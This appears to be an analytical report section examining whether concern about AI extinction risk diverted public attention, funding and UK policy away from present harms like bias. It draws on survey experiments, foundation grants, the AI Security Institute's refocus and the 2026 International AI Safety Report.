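Each experiment divided participants into four groups. Three groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's were about its immediate risks, and the third's were about its benefits. The control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

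Participants then rated AI's existential and immediate risks on up to three measures: capability, likelihood within ten years, and impact. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. The P values are adjusted for the number of tests, and the usual threshold for statistical significance is 0.05.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
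| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. Six of the seven figures for immediate risks are also positive, including the only clearly significant one, in Study 1. We would expect negative figures if the headlines had distracted people from those risks. Reading about extinction may have made people slightly more worried about AI in general.

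The exception is in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjusted P value just missed the usual significance threshold. This is the largest change in the table, and it is what the distraction hypothesis predicts.

Study 3 did not replicate the fall. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which would be hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42. But half of the participants in Study 2 were British and none in Study 3 were, so Study 3 could have missed a fall that occurred only among British participants.

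In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones. The experiments measured opinions right after people read a few headlines, and years of apocalyptic coverage could have a different effect. However, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined news media in 27 countries and found that existential risk was a small part of their reporting on AI, which concentrated on risks that were already materialising. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation.

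Even a perfect survey of public concern could not show what governments and funders do. A person can worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias, but an institute with 100 researchers can't move 20 of them to a new subject without taking them away from something else. It could also close its programme on bias while public concern about bias stayed the same. A small number of people make these decisions, and they hear from companies, advisers and foreign governments as well as from voters.

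### Where the money went

There is little evidence on funding, and most of it concerns American charities. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the statement on extinction, Ford gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ford's grants to Gebru's research institute also rose, from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms.

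These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in funding, but they don't rule out a slower loss. Foundations take months to approve a grant, and these groups might have received even more if nobody had talked about extinction.

Work on existential risk can attract much more money than work on bias. Thorstad notes that the Future of Life Institute alone received over $600 million for work on existential risk. This suggests that some donors care far more about extinction than about bias, but it is evidence of distraction only if the money would otherwise have gone to work on bias. A donor who thinks AI may kill everyone might otherwise have given the money to pandemic research.

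### The British institute that stopped working on bias

In September 2023, the British government closed the independent advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation without a public announcement, and the centre lost work on AI's present harms. The Record contrasted the board's practical concerns with those of Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, who was preparing an international summit on AI safety. A former board member said that existential risks "seem to be the current focus, at least in the PM's office" (The Next Web, 2023).

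This is the best British evidence for distraction, but it is only a coincidence in time and one person's impression. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board*, the government said it preferred to draw on a wider pool of outside experts. Later that year, when official interest in extinction was at its height, Sunak set up the AI Safety Institute, whose remit ran from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks.

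The UK dropped bias from its AI Safety Institute's priorities on February 14, 2025, after a change of government. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that it would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". It would work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team on criminal misuse.

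Talk of existential risk is a poor explanation for this change. Meyer reported at the time that the institute seemed to have dropped the danger of losing control of AI along with bias. That impression was wrong, since Kyle wrote in his letter that the country cannot afford to ignore risks from the models themselves. But he raised the subject only near the end, after a long account of crime and national security. If fear of extinction had led the institute to drop bias, we would expect it to be more prominent in the letter.

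Security policy is a much better explanation. It is the reason Kyle gave, and later in 2025 he also told the Alan Turing Institute, a national centre for AI research, to turn towards defence, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the AI Security Institute, said it had focused on security from the start. That is only partly right, because the institute had also invited grant applications on social harms.

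Party politics may explain why the government made a point of announcing what the institute would *not* do. A minister could have announced a focus on weapons and fraud without mentioning bias or free speech. Meyer sees the change as part of a British effort to align with the Trump administration, which opposes diversity programmes. Earlier that week, Britain and the United States had both refused to sign a declaration at the Paris AI summit that called for inclusive AI. Still, no public document shows that the US government influenced the decision, and Kyle told reporters that the institute's work "won't change".

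How much the work on bias suffered depends on who took it over. Kyle assigned it to his own department, through a competition for projects that reduce discrimination and efforts to check AI products before people rely on them. A few weeks earlier, however, the department had broken up the team that succeeded the data ethics centre and moved its staff closer to work on AI adoption. DSIT (2025) described this as a way to strengthen responsible adoption. The government has since dissolved the department, and Verdict reports fears that handing over its AI work will make it less clear who is accountable for it. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, had warned in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that it was unclear whether any plan for such harms remained, a warning that looks more justified now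 than it did then.

### The narrower safety report

The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at Sunak's summit, is an assessment of AI's risks by more than 100 experts. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cover only "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI's abilities. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, as they acknowledge in a footnote.

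The contents of the new edition don't support the idea that catastrophic risk has displaced bias. Only one of its eight chapters on risks is about loss of control. The others cover criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, jobs, and human autonomy. Several of these harms are already happening, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, so they did not drop bias for being a present harm.

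In his foreword, Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the project, gives two reasons for the narrower scope: rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and a narrower report would complement other work, including a new United Nations scientific panel on AI. The second reason is sensible if the panel covers bias. The first fits the evidence less well, because bias in frontier models is uncertain too. Recent models have reversed or lost the preference for white names, yet they still mark down African American English, and more capable models write stories with just as many harmful stereotypes as less capable ones. A report on frontier AI could easily have included these findings.

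Concern about extinction may have indirectly influenced the change. The summit's declaration singled out risks at the frontier, including loss of control, and the 2026 edition cites it to justify the new focus. But the 2025 edition came from the same summit and still covered bias, so the declaration can't explain the change by itself.

Security policy may also explain the change. The UK AI Security Institute provides part of the report's secretariat, and planning for the 2026 edition began in February 2025, the same month Kyle told the institute not to work on bias. The timing suggests a link, but the writers had full discretion over the content, the foreword says the change followed extensive consultation, and nothing in the report connects the two decisions. The report also shows no sign of party politics, and experts nominated by governments as different as those of China, India and Germany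 advised on it.
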